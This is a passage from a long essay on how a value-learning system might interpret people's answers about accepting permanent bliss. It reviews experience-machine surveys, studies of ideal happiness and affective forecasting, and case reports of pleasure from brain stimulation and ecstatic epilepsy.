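This is the most discouraging result for anyone who expects people to welcome bliss, but the question differs from the offer. Participants were asked to approve of a future for everyone, which somebody could reject while wanting bliss for themselves. The comparison with heroin also suggests addiction and squalor, which the offer rules out. According to the encyclopedia, some participants may have imagined the machine as boring or disgusting. Inglis included everybody so that worries about abandoning others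 wouldn't affect the answers, but according to the encyclopedia this may have encouraged moral judgements instead.

### When both lives feel the same

In most of these surveys the machine offers more pleasure than reality, so someone could value reality highly and still choose the machine. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine*, argues that this undermines the conclusion De Brigard and Weijers drew. Many people may believe that pleasure and reality are both good for them, but that pleasure matters more. This would explain why De Brigard's students were more willing to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

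To test this, Cosker-Rowland rewrote the story about Boris so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine and in reality. Boris also had to choose between two new lives, so neither was the status quo. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

A 90% majority is impressive, but it shows very little about how much people value reality. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call this the freebie problem. Geist (2024), in *Is The Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, sets it out with a short calculation. Let $x$ be the value of the experiences, which is the same in both lives, $y$ the extra value of reality if it has any, and $p$ the probability that only experiences count. Then

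$$\text{machine} = x, \qquad \text{reality} = x + (1-p)\,y$$

Someone who is 99% sure that only experiences count should still choose reality, because it costs nothing and might be worth something.

Cosker-Rowland's survey gave people no way to say that the two lives were equally good, a serious mistake according to the encyclopedia. But participants also explained their answers. Most of those who chose reality said that reality matters in itself, and only one of the 73 would have preferred a "makes no difference" box. So most probably weren't choosing reality just to be safe.

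The result still doesn't show what they would give up for it. If engagement stood in for reality in the two-feature example, the answers would show only that engagement has some weight. The weight on pleasure could still be 0.1 or 0.9. With pleasure capped at 10, someone with a weight of 0.1 should refuse the offer, and someone with a weight of 0.9 should accept it.

### Whether more careful people answer better

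Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence against the idea that philosophers' decades of work on the experience machine make their answers less sensitive to irrelevant details. Philosophers answered different versions of the story inconsistently and were only slightly more consistent than other people. Of those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others gave reasons that contradicted the terms of the story, such as one philosopher's reason that a girlfriend would be sad.

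That answer breaks the rules, but it is also an excellent reason to refuse a real machine. Löhr's figures therefore show that philosophers find it hard to set such reasons aside, not that the reasons are bad. A designer should test several wordings of the offer on experts, as on everyone else.

Smith's 2011 article also objected, more radically, that people answering a survey can't adopt the state of mind of someone who really faces the decision. Weijers replied in *We can test the experience machine* (2012) that the answers of rational subjects, such as students in a class, can be believed. Smith responded in *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine* that such students are probably in the wrong emotional state, which makes the tests "almost worthless". He compares the tests to studying whether people help others, or how they respond to authority, by asking them to pretend. The encyclopedia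 answers that people who don't face the real choice are probably calmer and more rational, so their judgements may be a better guide to what is valuable.

Both sides have a point, because they want the surveys for different purposes. Smith is right to worry if the surveys are meant to predict what people would choose, and hypothetical bias is another reason for doubt. Calmness is an advantage if they are meant to show what people would approve of on reflection, but none of these studies gave people weeks to reflect, so they are limited evidence of that too.

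### How happy people would like to be

Other surveys ask people how much happiness they would ideally have, without mentioning machines or pills. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) put this question to 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, then repeated it in 27 countries. The abstract gives 6,239 people for the second study, but only 5,650 remained after the researchers removed those who failed an attention check or lived elsewhere.

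Participants rated their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, health, freedom and self-esteem on a scale from 0 to 100. For happiness, 0 meant "only sadness, no happiness ever" and 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". For pleasure, 100 meant "continuous pleasure". Ideals mostly fell between 70 and 80, and in the first study fewer than one person in ten chose 100 for happiness.

*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) analysed two other datasets, which together covered 61 countries. Only around 15% of the roughly 13,000 people in the newer dataset gave the highest possible happiness score as their ideal, although 97% wanted at least a little happiness. Ideals were higher in richer, more democratic, more individualistic and better educated countries. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD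 World of Happiness*, over 80% of participants in Germany and Iceland had an ideal above "very happy", while 70% in Bhutan, Ghana, Nigeria, Japan and Pakistan had one below it.

People might give a moderate answer because they have thought about it and want some sadness in their lives, because they tend to avoid the ends of rating scales, or because they don't believe happiness without sadness is possible. So although these results seem to suggest that most people would refuse perfect happiness, they don't establish it.

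Hornsey and colleagues give several arguments against the rating-scale explanation. People from what they call holistic cultures, such as China and Japan, had lower ideals for themselves but not clearly lower ideals for society, although the scales were similar. Indonesia and the Philippines, which are Asian but not holistic by the researchers' definition, had some of the highest ideals. People also gave moderate answers when they could write in any number.

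The first two arguments concern differences between cultures, so they don't explain why averages everywhere are below 100. The write-in questions help more, but the one about ideal IQ also included a reference point, a diagram that labelled 100 as average and 160 as exceptionally gifted. The average answer in the first study was about 123.

The question on health is the best evidence that people don't generally avoid the top of the scale. More than a third of the people in the first study chose 100 for health, on a scale that also ran from 0 to 100, so they were willing to use the end of the scale when they wanted what it described. Still, "completely healthy" sounds entirely good, while "no sadness ever" may suggest somebody who wouldn't grieve for their own mother, so the labels could explain part of the difference.

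Disbelief probably has some effect too. Hornsey and colleagues asked how long people would like to live, first if they aged normally and then if a magic pill kept them young forever. The median rose from 90 years to 120, so many of the first answers must have reflected a wish to avoid old age. People answering the happiness question were not promised that a life without sadness would stay interesting, or that happiness would last with nothing to compare it with. Someone who thinks joy depends on contrast might therefore choose 75, but the offer of permanent bliss stipulates that the bliss never fades.

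But even when people were offered eternal youth and explicitly invited to write "Forever", only 29.3% did so. In the research by Krys and colleagues, about a quarter of people did not wish to be happier, although they were below the top of the scale. Paul Bain, one of Hornsey's co-authors, concludes that most people want more happiness than sadness but don't want to get rid of sadness altogether. That is probably right for many people.

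Krys and colleagues asked participants how an "ideal or perfect person" would rate their satisfaction with life, rather than what participants wanted for themselves, which makes the answers harder to interpret. Someone might think an ideal person would be modest or always see room for improvement, yet still want more happiness for themselves. Satisfaction with life also differs from pleasure. A person in permanent bliss might feel wonderful even though their earlier self would have judged that life a failure.

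Ideals may also depend on what people are used to. In both datasets, countries with happier people had higher ideals, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.83. This could be another form of attachment to the status quo, though high ideals might also help make people happy. Krys and colleagues warn that patterns among countries need not hold for individuals.

Someone whose carefully considered ideal is 75 might still accept 100, because the offer is a choice between 100 and the life they have. Suppose they mind too much happiness exactly as much as too little. If their present life is at 60, it is 15 points from their ideal and perfect happiness is 25 points away, so they should refuse. If their present life is at 40, it is 35 points from their ideal, so they should accept. Two people with the same ideal could therefore give opposite answers, with the less happy one accepting.

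### What survives a change of wording

The table compares the machine and pill surveys. For De Brigard's versions, the last column gives the share who stayed in the machine.

| Survey | What people considered | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Inglis | Constant pleasure for every being | 5% |
| Cosker-Rowland | Machine for a stranger, no happier than reality | 10% |
| Weijers | Nozick's machine | 16% |
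| Hindriks and Douven | Machine, short description | 29% |
| Weijers | Machine, family stays outside | 42% |
| De Brigard | Staying in, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard | Staying in, real life in Monaco | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Experience pill | 53% |
| Weijers | Machine for a stranger who has lived both ways | 55% |
| Weijers | Machine, family has already entered | 68% |
| De Brigard | Staying in, real life in prison | 87% |

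The surveys differed in both participants and wording, so the table can't show how much each difference affected the results. But it does show that no majority view on such offers holds across all the versions. A designer could find a survey to support the claim that people reject artificial happiness, or the claim that they welcome it.

The finding that people disagree does hold. Some accepted the offer even in its least popular versions, and some chose reality even when it meant prison. This supports asking each person separately. But if people partly constructed their preferences while answering, some would have answered differently on another version of the survey.

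The most dependable finding in the surveys of ideal happiness is that few people choose the maximum. Under 10% did in one project and around 15% in the other, even though the questions and scales differed. Average ideals were also fairly stable. Hornsey and colleagues surveyed nine countries and regions in both of their studies, and each one's average for the five personal ideals changed by less than five points between them. Answers about eternal youth were much less stable. The median desired lifespan rose from 150 to 500 years in Peru and fell from about 200 to 120 in China.

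How countries compare depends heavily on the question. Krys and colleagues found the highest ideals in north-western Europe and significantly lower ones in Latin America. In the second study by Hornsey and colleagues, which averaged happiness with pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem, Mexico ranked first of the 27 countries, Brazil second and Germany fifth from the bottom. A learner that used nationality to guess who wants bliss would rate Germans as keen if it relied on Krys and colleagues' survey and reluctant if it relied on Hornsey and colleagues'.

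## Discounting people's predictions of how they would feel

A learner that can't go by nationality has to go by what each person says about the offer. Their answer will depend partly on an affective forecast, a prediction of how a future event would make them feel. Psychologists have found many errors in these forecasts, but the best-known ones concern feelings that fade, so they may not give a designer reason to discount every answer about permanent bliss.

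### How psychologists test a forecast

Researchers ask people to predict how they will feel some time after an event. When that time comes, they ask the same people how they feel and compare the two answers. If they can't follow the same people, they compare one group's predictions with reports from another group who have experienced the event.

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, compared people's predictions of how they would feel with how people actually felt after six unwelcome events: the end of a romance, failure to get a permanent university post, an election defeat, unflattering feedback about one's personality, a news story about a child's death, and rejection by an employer. They concluded that people overestimate how long bad feelings will last. To explain this, they proposed that the mind has something like an immune system, which helps people see a misfortune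 in a less painful way. People don't notice it working, so they leave it out of their predictions.

Another cause is focalism, thinking only about the event and forgetting everything else that will be happening. Football fans who imagine their team winning forget that they will also have essays to write. In a study by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, fans made less extreme predictions after listing how they would spend their time in the days after the match. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) describes a related mistake. When people judge how happy a blind person is, they tend to imagine becoming blind instead of being blind.

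Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, measured how large such errors can be. They studied 49 people with kidney failure, who needed a machine to clean their blood three times a week, and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, and rated their mood at each beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

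The patients reported a mostly pleasant life, averaging 0.70. The healthy people averaged 0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when the healthy people imagined having been on dialysis for a year or more, they predicted a mostly unpleasant life, averaging −0.38.

The patients, in turn, overestimated how good it would feel to be healthy. They thought their mood would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above what the healthy people reported. They made this mistake even though most of them presumably remembered being healthy, since they had been on dialysis for about three years on average.

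Only about a third of the patients invited agreed to take part, but those who declined reported a similar average mood. Patients may also have lowered their standards for what counts as pleasant. Riis and colleagues doubt this, because in related work the gap between patients' ratings and other people's was larger when the points on the scale were clearly defined.

### Whether the question causes the error

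People also mispredict how good events will make them feel, but the size of the error depends on what they are asked afterwards. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, asked students three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. His supporters predicted about 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 9. After he won, supporters who were asked how happy they were in general reported less happiness than they had predicted, while those asked how happy they were about his election reported slightly more.

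Levine and colleagues argue that many people misunderstand the usual question. Someone who has just imagined an election victory and is then asked "In general, how happy will you feel?" may think it means "How happy will you feel about the victory?" When the researchers asked other students how they had understood the general question, at least three-quarters chose an interpretation like this.

They then tried to prevent the misunderstanding in a study of exam grades. Before the general question, they asked some students how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students who did worse than they had expected, these extra questions reduced the gap between average predicted and reported happiness by about two-thirds, from 1.94 points to 0.63.

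They also pooled 84 studies, dividing the gap between predicted and reported feelings by the spread of people's answers. The result averaged 0.80, a large effect, when researchers waited and then asked people how they felt in general. When researchers asked immediately, or asked about the event itself, the averages ranged from −0.01 to 0.37 and none differed clearly from zero. Five of the six 1998 studies had effects between 0.46 and 1.06, and the sixth, on break-ups, had an effect of −0.10.

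Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that this analysis left out studies that contradicted it and miscoded some it included. By their calculation, people also overestimated their feelings about the event itself, by about 0.5 on the same measure. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, defended their coding and repeated the study about the child's death. People who had read only a summary predicted that the full article would make them feel bad, at 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers reported 4.33 immediately afterwards, which was not clearly different from the prediction, but only 2.93 after watching a neutral video for two minutes.

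Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood. Later experiments on an election, exam grades and losing small sums of money fit this pattern, in that people predicted the strength of their feelings about the event well but overestimated how often they would have them. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, still describe the overestimation as persistent, and report that for certain life events it depends on whether the event is good or bad.

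Permanent bliss doesn't depend on what the person is thinking about, so they would generally feel as good as they did when thinking about the offer. Someone who misunderstands the question could therefore make the opposite error. They might imagine thinking about the children they no longer see and predict misery, although by definition they would feel wonderful even then.

### Predicting from a different state

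A person's current state can also affect their predictions. In *Hot-cold empathy gaps and medical decision making*, Loewenstein (2005) calls states such as craving, pain and fear "hot" and calm states "cold". People in a cold state underestimate how much a hot state would change what they want. People in a hot state underestimate how much it is affecting them, so they overestimate how long their present wishes will last.

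Gary Badger and colleagues (2007) studied this in people dependent on opioids who were taking buprenorphine, a medicine that relieves craving. According to The Psychologist, participants valued an extra dose to be received five days later at a median of $60 if they were craving when asked and $35 if they were not. Their craving when asked did not indicate how much they would need the dose five days later, yet it raised their valuation by about 70%. Participants who were craving valued an immediate dose at $75. In a 2008 experiment by Michael Sayette and colleagues, smokers who were not craving likewise underestimated how much they would value a cigarette in a later session when they were craving.

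Other research on people with opioid dependence found that craving raised what they would pay for things connected with their drug use, but not for other things they liked equally well. Pain or despair might likewise make relief seem more valuable without making the rest of life seem less valuable.

Someone who considers the offer during a bad winter will probably overestimate how long they will keep wanting relief, and on a good day they may forget how much they wanted it. This is another reason to ask the questions months apart. Loewenstein adds that people make the same errors about one another, so a comfortable doctor acting as a mentor might underestimate how much a patient in pain wants the offer.

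The obvious state from which to judge a dose of buprenorphine is the one the person will be in when they receive it. The equivalent for the offer of permanent bliss would be the bliss itself, but nobody can be in that state before deciding whether to accept.

### Asking somebody who has been there

If imagination is unreliable, people could rely on reports from others who have had the experience. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested this in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). In one experiment, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others knew only how much another woman, a stranger, had enjoyed meeting him. Knowing the stranger's rating halved the error in their predictions, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. The comparison included only 25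 women, but a second experiment with 88 students had a similar result. The students predicted how they would feel about an unflattering assessment of their personality. Those who knew only how another student had felt made errors 63% smaller than those who had read descriptions of the possible assessments.

Most people did not believe this would work. Three-quarters of the women thought the photograph and profile would have given them the better prediction.

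Another person's report can also reflect things that nobody thought to mention. *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) describes an experiment in which people were going to receive a prize and then do a tedious task. Some knew what the prize was, and they predicted their feelings badly, perhaps because they forgot about the task. Others knew only how an earlier participant had felt, and they predicted their own feelings accurately, since the boredom had already affected that participant's mood.

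Outside a laboratory, people usually know about the event as well as others' reactions to it. Walsh and Ayton therefore asked 591 people to imagine being diagnosed with kidney disease and predict their happiness a year later. Some read only a description of the disease and its treatment, some saw only the average happiness rating of ten patients, which was 6.5 out of 9, and some received both. Those who had only the patients' rating made the highest predictions, though still below 6.5. Those who had only the description made the lowest, and those who had both fell in between. People used the patients' experience but assumed they would be less happy than the patients were.

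These results suggest that a designer should look for people who have experienced something like the bliss being offered. In *Pleasure by Proxy* (Lambert, 2010), Gilbert says the experience must be recent, because people remember their past happiness poorly. He says the one question about happiness that they answer well is "how happy are you right now?" Someone already in permanent bliss could answer that perfectly, but the answer would be the same whether accepting had been wise or terrible. The clinical reports of people who felt intense pleasure and returned to ordinary life may therefore be more useful.

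### Which errors apply to the offer

The offer's bliss is permanent by definition. Psychologists often warn that a new car or an election victory will bring less lasting happiness than people expect, but that is no reason to doubt someone who predicts lasting happiness from the offer.

People may still predict too little happiness, which would make them too reluctant to choose bliss. Nobody has felt anything as good as perfect bliss, so they will probably imagine it as a stronger version of the best feeling they remember. They may also wrongly expect to get used to it, as they have to every other pleasure. The Happier Lives Institute mentions one exception to the tendency to overestimate, which psychologists call future anhedonia. People with this bias expect an event in the distant future to feel less intense than the same event would now. They may therefore also underestimate bliss if a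 designer asks about it years before anyone can provide it.

Ordinary life has no such guarantees, so the usual errors still apply to predictions about refusing bliss, and these errors make people too eager to accept it. Someone may fear that they would regret refusing for the rest of their life, when they would probably get over it, as people get over losing an election. Someone who has just learned that they need dialysis may want bliss to escape a misery that would mostly pass.

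Comparing the two lives side by side might also distort people's predictions of how they would feel, even though it makes the offer easier to judge. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues discuss the argument that people often predict their feelings while comparing options, but then experience only the option they chose. An ordinary life may look drab beside perfect bliss, but someone who refuses bliss will rarely think about it day to day.

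A short calculation shows how the errors combine. Let $b$ be how bliss would feel and $o$ how the person's ordinary life would feel, with hats for the person's predictions. The error in the predicted gain from accepting is

$$(\hat b - \hat o) - (b - o) = (\hat b - b) + (o - \hat o)$$

If bliss feels as good as anything can, nobody can overestimate it, so the first bracket is never above zero. The second bracket is positive whenever people underestimate how good their ordinary lives feel. Riis and colleagues found that healthy people estimated their typical mood at 0.67 when it measured 0.83, an error of 0.16. Their error in estimating mood on dialysis was 1.08.

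Suppose perfect bliss is at 2, the top of the mood scale, and people imagine it at 1.8. A healthy person then underestimates the gain by only 0.04 points, while someone who has just learned that they need dialysis overestimates it by 0.88. But the top of the scale is labeled "very pleasant", which is probably far short of perfect bliss. If bliss belongs at 5 and people still imagine it at 1.8, the healthy person underestimates the gain by about 3.0 points and the dialysis patient by about 2.1. No experiment has measured how far people's imagination falls short of perfect bliss, so people could be overestimating or underestimating the gain.

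### Errors about the rest of the life

People may be wrong about what their days would contain, as well as how they would feel. Focalism can make them too eager or too reluctant, depending on which part of the offer has their attention. Someone who thinks only about the pleasure may be too eager because they forget that they would probably stop seeing their friends, while someone who thinks only about the day they say goodbye may be too reluctant because they imagine that grief continuing.

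The two-feature example shows why a designer can't easily tell which answers are mistaken. Suppose someone gives pleasure and engagement equal weight, and their ordinary life is worth 6.

| What the person imagines | Pleasure | Engagement | Value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure like the best they have known | 10 | 0 | 5 | No |
| Pleasure that soon fades to its usual level | 6 | 0 | 3 | No |
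| Great pleasure, with friends and work as before | 10 | 6 | 8 | Yes |

As before, the offer is worth 15 to this person if pleasure has no cap, so both "no" answers are mistakes and the "yes" is right, even though it is based on a false picture. If pleasure is capped at 10, the offer is worth 5, so the "no" answers are right and the "yes" is wrong. The designer would need to know whether the cap applies to decide which answers to correct, but that is part of what the learner was trying to find out by asking the person.

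Even if most people's errors made them too reluctant, it would be unsafe to count some of their refusals as acceptances. A designer can instead correct the false belief and let the person answer again. Before each question, the person could describe an ordinary Tuesday ten years after accepting the offer, including whom they would see, what they would do and how they would feel. If they say they would be bored, the designer can point out that the offer rules out boredom. If they mention dinner with their sister, the designer can remind them that the dinners would probably have stopped. They should then describe an ordinary Tuesday ten years after refusing, because people also misjudge the lives they already have.

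The exam-grade study gives some reason to expect that clearer questions would help. Walsh and Ayton also cite work by Peter Ubel and colleagues, who improved people's predictions about illness by drawing their attention to adaptation. A designer could use that exercise when people predict their life after refusing bliss, but not when they predict bliss itself, which they would never get used to. The fixed script needs to include both kinds of correction.

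Some refusals don't depend on a forecast of feelings. Riis and colleagues note that people also value meaning, achievement and identity, which may be quite independent of mood. Someone might correctly predict that they would feel wonderful and not miss their sister, and still refuse because they don't want to become a person who wouldn't miss her. Research on affective forecasting gives a learner no grounds for discounting that answer.

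## Weighing the reports of people who have felt intense pleasure

A few people have felt pleasure intense enough to compare with bliss and then returned to ordinary life. Some had electrodes in their brains, some have a rare kind of epilepsy, and others meditate or have taken opioids. People can predict a feeling better from strangers' reports than by imagining it, so a designer has good reason to consult these people and examine what they chose afterward. But none of them was choosing permanent bliss, and many were ill, so their choices often have other explanations.

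### Turning the current up and down

The most precise report concerns a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, surgeons had eased his symptoms by implanting electrodes to stimulate his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When the stimulator needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10.

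| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

The two men agreed on 3 volts, which left the patient feeling roughly normal and wouldn't drain the $5,000 battery too quickly. The next day the patient asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up before he went home, because he felt he needed to be a "little happier" in the weeks ahead. Synofzik refused and explained that people should leave room for their mood to vary naturally. The patient gave in but soon stopped coming for check-ups.

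He had felt a 10 and given it up, but his agreement to 3 volts may not have been a considered refusal of intense pleasure. He reached it with a doctor who had other things to consider, including the battery. The request is better evidence of what he wanted, because it was his own idea and he'd had a night to think about it. He was also in a fairly ordinary mood when he made it, with the 10 fresh in his memory. Even so, he was asking for a little more happiness for a few weeks, from a device that a doctor could turn down again.

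The anxiety at 5 volts suggests that nobody could produce perfect bliss just by adding more current. It is no reason to refuse the offer, because the bliss on offer is perfect by definition.

The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys has described a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who suddenly felt very happy during stimulation, although her compulsions did not improve at first. She asked him to leave the settings as they were because she finally felt well. He told her that his job was to relieve her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off. She made her request while the current was on, and how much approval given in such a state should count is debatable. She also had an obvious reason for the request, since without the current she would be just as ill and less happy.

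In both cases the doctor made the final decision. A value learner that read only the settings in the medical records would find a man at 3 volts and a woman with no current, and might wrongly infer that each preferred that setting.

Even the patients' requests are only weak evidence, because neither patient had to give anything up. In the two-feature example, asking for more happiness resembles choosing a life at $(8, 6)$ over one at $(6, 6)$. Under the usual choice model, $p$ predicts that 88 in 100 people will ask, the average predicts 73, and $e$ predicts 50. If the three functions started with equal weights, one request would change the weights to about 42%, 35% and 24%. That favours pleasure slightly, but it doesn't show what either patient would have done if more happiness had meant losing their friends.

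A wish for bliss can also be hard to tell from a wish for relief. The neurologist Helen Mayberg treats depression by stimulating a small region called area 25, which is not one of the brain's main reward areas. Her first patient felt a sudden calm and compared it to seeing the first green shoots after a long winter. The feeling vanished when the current stopped. Other patients felt a similar lift, but their lasting improvement came gradually and involved no euphoria. Mayberg says she has removed something that was bothering them rather than given them anything. The German patient may likewise have wanted mainly to get further away from his anxiety.

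Mayberg expects people with electrodes in their reward system to demand more and more current. Her colleague Thomas Schläpfer, who treats depression by stimulating that system, told Nautilus that he had never seen even hypomania in patients with electrodes in the area he targets. He said the worst effect of too much current there was a tingling like that from too much coffee. The two are rivals, and Nautilus gives no figures that would settle their disagreement.

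### A dial she couldn't leave alone

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old American woman who, unlike the German man and Denys's patient, controlled the current herself. Surgeons had put an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She found that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations.

Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report. The woman kept the current at 75% of its maximum and often added short bursts at full power. At her worst she did this all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. She continued despite episodes of rapid heartbeat. Sometimes she begged for help limiting her access to the stimulator, then soon demanded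 it back. Portenoy et al. add that stimulation made her left side weak and numb and impaired her verbal abilities.

The bursts never led to orgasm, and according to *The Erotic Button*, a newsletter article about the case, she called the experience "pleasant discomfort". The neuroscientist Kent Berridge told the newsletter that nobody would sign up for such an electrode based on her description. A learner that counted turns of the dial would instead conclude that stimulation was the best thing in her life. Nautilus makes a similar assumption when it says the stimulation felt so good that she ignored all other discomforts.

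The same doubt applies to the patients of Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* recounts that Heath began implanting electrodes in the 1950s in institutionalized patients with epilepsy, schizophrenia or depression. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes an experiment that his group published in 1963. A 35-year-old man could use a lever and a button to activate electrodes in eight parts of his brain. The researchers had labelled the electrodes "rewarding" or "aversive", and they kept changing which ones the controls activated. They had taken the design from research on rats, cats, monkeys and dolphins, which measures reward by what the animals do because animals can't describe what they feel.

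Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old man called B-19, who had epilepsy and had been in hospital repeatedly with suicidal depression. In his published report, Heath wrote that the man stimulated himself into overwhelming euphoria and protested when the researchers disconnected him. But according to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, the man kept pressing the button without expressing any delight, and Heath wondered whether the man was bad at expressing his feelings.

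Heath was using the stimulation to try to make B-19 heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* notes that American psychiatry officially classed homosexuality as a "sexual deviation" at the time. Mind Hacks describes B-19 as consenting, but a suicidal patient had little freedom to disappoint his doctor. Heath's other work is also a reason for distrust. proto.life's *The Shocking Thing About the Brain* (2018) reports that he tested LSD and another drug on African-American prisoners without their knowledge, allegedly for the CIA. Mind Hacks found no reliable source for the claim that the CIA funded him.

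Doubts about whether patients consented freely also cast doubt on their reports. Someone who depends on a doctor may press a button because the doctor seems to want it, and may call the feeling pleasant for the same reason. Outsiders also provided little check in the early years. In *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, Baumeister (2000) found that nearly all published accounts praised the work for almost twenty years, and that sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s.

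### Wanting a thing without liking it

Berridge has long studied the possibility that people can feel driven towards something they don't enjoy. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) separates "wanting", the pull of a reward or a reminder of it, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. Of the two, only wanting depends on dopamine, which many scientists long assumed was the brain's pleasure chemical. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach) attributes wanting to a large, widespread brain system and liking to a few small "hot spots".

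The idea came from an experiment on rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. They never ate or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when researchers put a sweet solution in the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats did. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats try harder to get food but didn't make them show more enjoyment of it.

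Drugs can separate the two in people as well. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine levels, doesn't make ordinary people rate their pleasure higher. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) gave people a drug that blocks the brain's opioid receptors. It reduced their pleasure in erotic pictures, as well as their brain activity when the picture appeared, but not while they waited for it.

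The most striking example for anyone who relies on revealed preferences involves cocaine users who could press either of two buttons. On one day, one button gave them salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing each about equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users in a similar study worked for a tiny dose of morphine they mistook for a placebo, but would not work for an actual placebo.

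Some medicines for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, for instance to gamble or shop. Some patients crave their L-DOPA and take far more than prescribed, though they don't like it any more than other patients do.

Robinson and Berridge are reviewing their own theory, and other researchers explain addiction by habit, by the misery of withdrawal, or as an ordinary choice. We also can't rule out Heath's suspicion about B-19, since a person may enjoy something without saying so. But the distinction between wanting and liking doesn't depend on who is right about addiction, because the results with L-DOPA and the opioid blocker would need explaining even if nobody had ever become addicted.

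For a value learner, wanting is another source of underdetermination. Suppose someone chooses stimulation over everything else 98% of the time. In the usual choice model, that means stimulation is ahead by a reward gap of about 3.9. The learner can divide the gap into a part for liking, $\ell$, and a part for urge, $u$:

$$\ell + u = \ln\frac{0.98}{0.02} \approx 3.9$$

The person may like stimulation much more than anything else and feel no special urge, so that $\ell = 3.9$ and $u = 0$. Or they may like it slightly less than ordinary life and feel a very strong urge, with $\ell = -1$ and $u = 4.9$. More records of the same choices would not show which is true, but asking the person how the stimulation feels might.

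The German man rated how he felt at that moment as a 10, which is evidence of liking. His request the next day could reflect liking, wanting, or a hope of less anxiety. Denys's patient said she felt well, which suggests she liked the stimulation. The woman with the dial clearly wanted the stimulation, but by her own description she liked it only moderately. The accounts of B-19 conflict.

The woman with the dial is also the only one of these patients who gave up family and ordinary life for the stimulation, the kind of sacrifice the offer would probably require. Her choice would be the best available evidence about the offer if she had plainly enjoyed the stimulation. Similarly, many people have sacrificed their families and work for heroin, but a learner can't assume they did so because it felt good enough to be worth it.

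### Seizures that patients want to keep

There is much less doubt that people with ecstatic epilepsy like what they feel. Their seizures begin with a few seconds of bliss, which *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy* (Picard, 2023) describes as physical well-being, a sense of unity with the surroundings, and a feeling that everything has become clear. This phase usually lasts no more than half a minute, though patients describe an "eternal now". They may then lose consciousness or have convulsions.

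Fyodor Dostoevsky had such seizures. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some People Experience Blissful Ecstasy Right Before a Seizure* quotes him telling a friend that for a few seconds of this bliss a person would gladly give up ten years of life, or even all of it. Ten years contain about 316 million seconds, so if the bliss lasted five seconds, each second of it would be worth more than 60 million seconds of ordinary life. A learner that took his statement literally would have to abandon any low cap on the value of pleasure. But nobody was offering him the exchange, and he may have been exaggerating, as people do when they say they would die for a cigarette.

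*Partial epilepsy with "ecstatic" seizures* (Åsheim Hansen and Brodtkorb, 2003) provides better evidence because it covers 11 consecutive patients, not only the most eloquent. Eight wished to have seizures, five could bring them on, and four did not follow their treatment. With so few patients, the true share who want their seizures could be from about 39% to 94%.

Boing Boing's *Ecstatic epilepsy seizures* (2009) quotes a description of a man who, when relaxed, could sometimes start a seizure by "opening up mentally" and tensing his muscles. He enjoyed the seizures so much that he could barely hear people speaking to him, and for about an hour afterwards he was tired and had trouble expressing himself. *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures* (Gschwind and Picard, 2016) lists 52 published cases, including a woman who admitted taking less of her medicine to enhance her seizures and another who brought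 hers on by getting close to a television.

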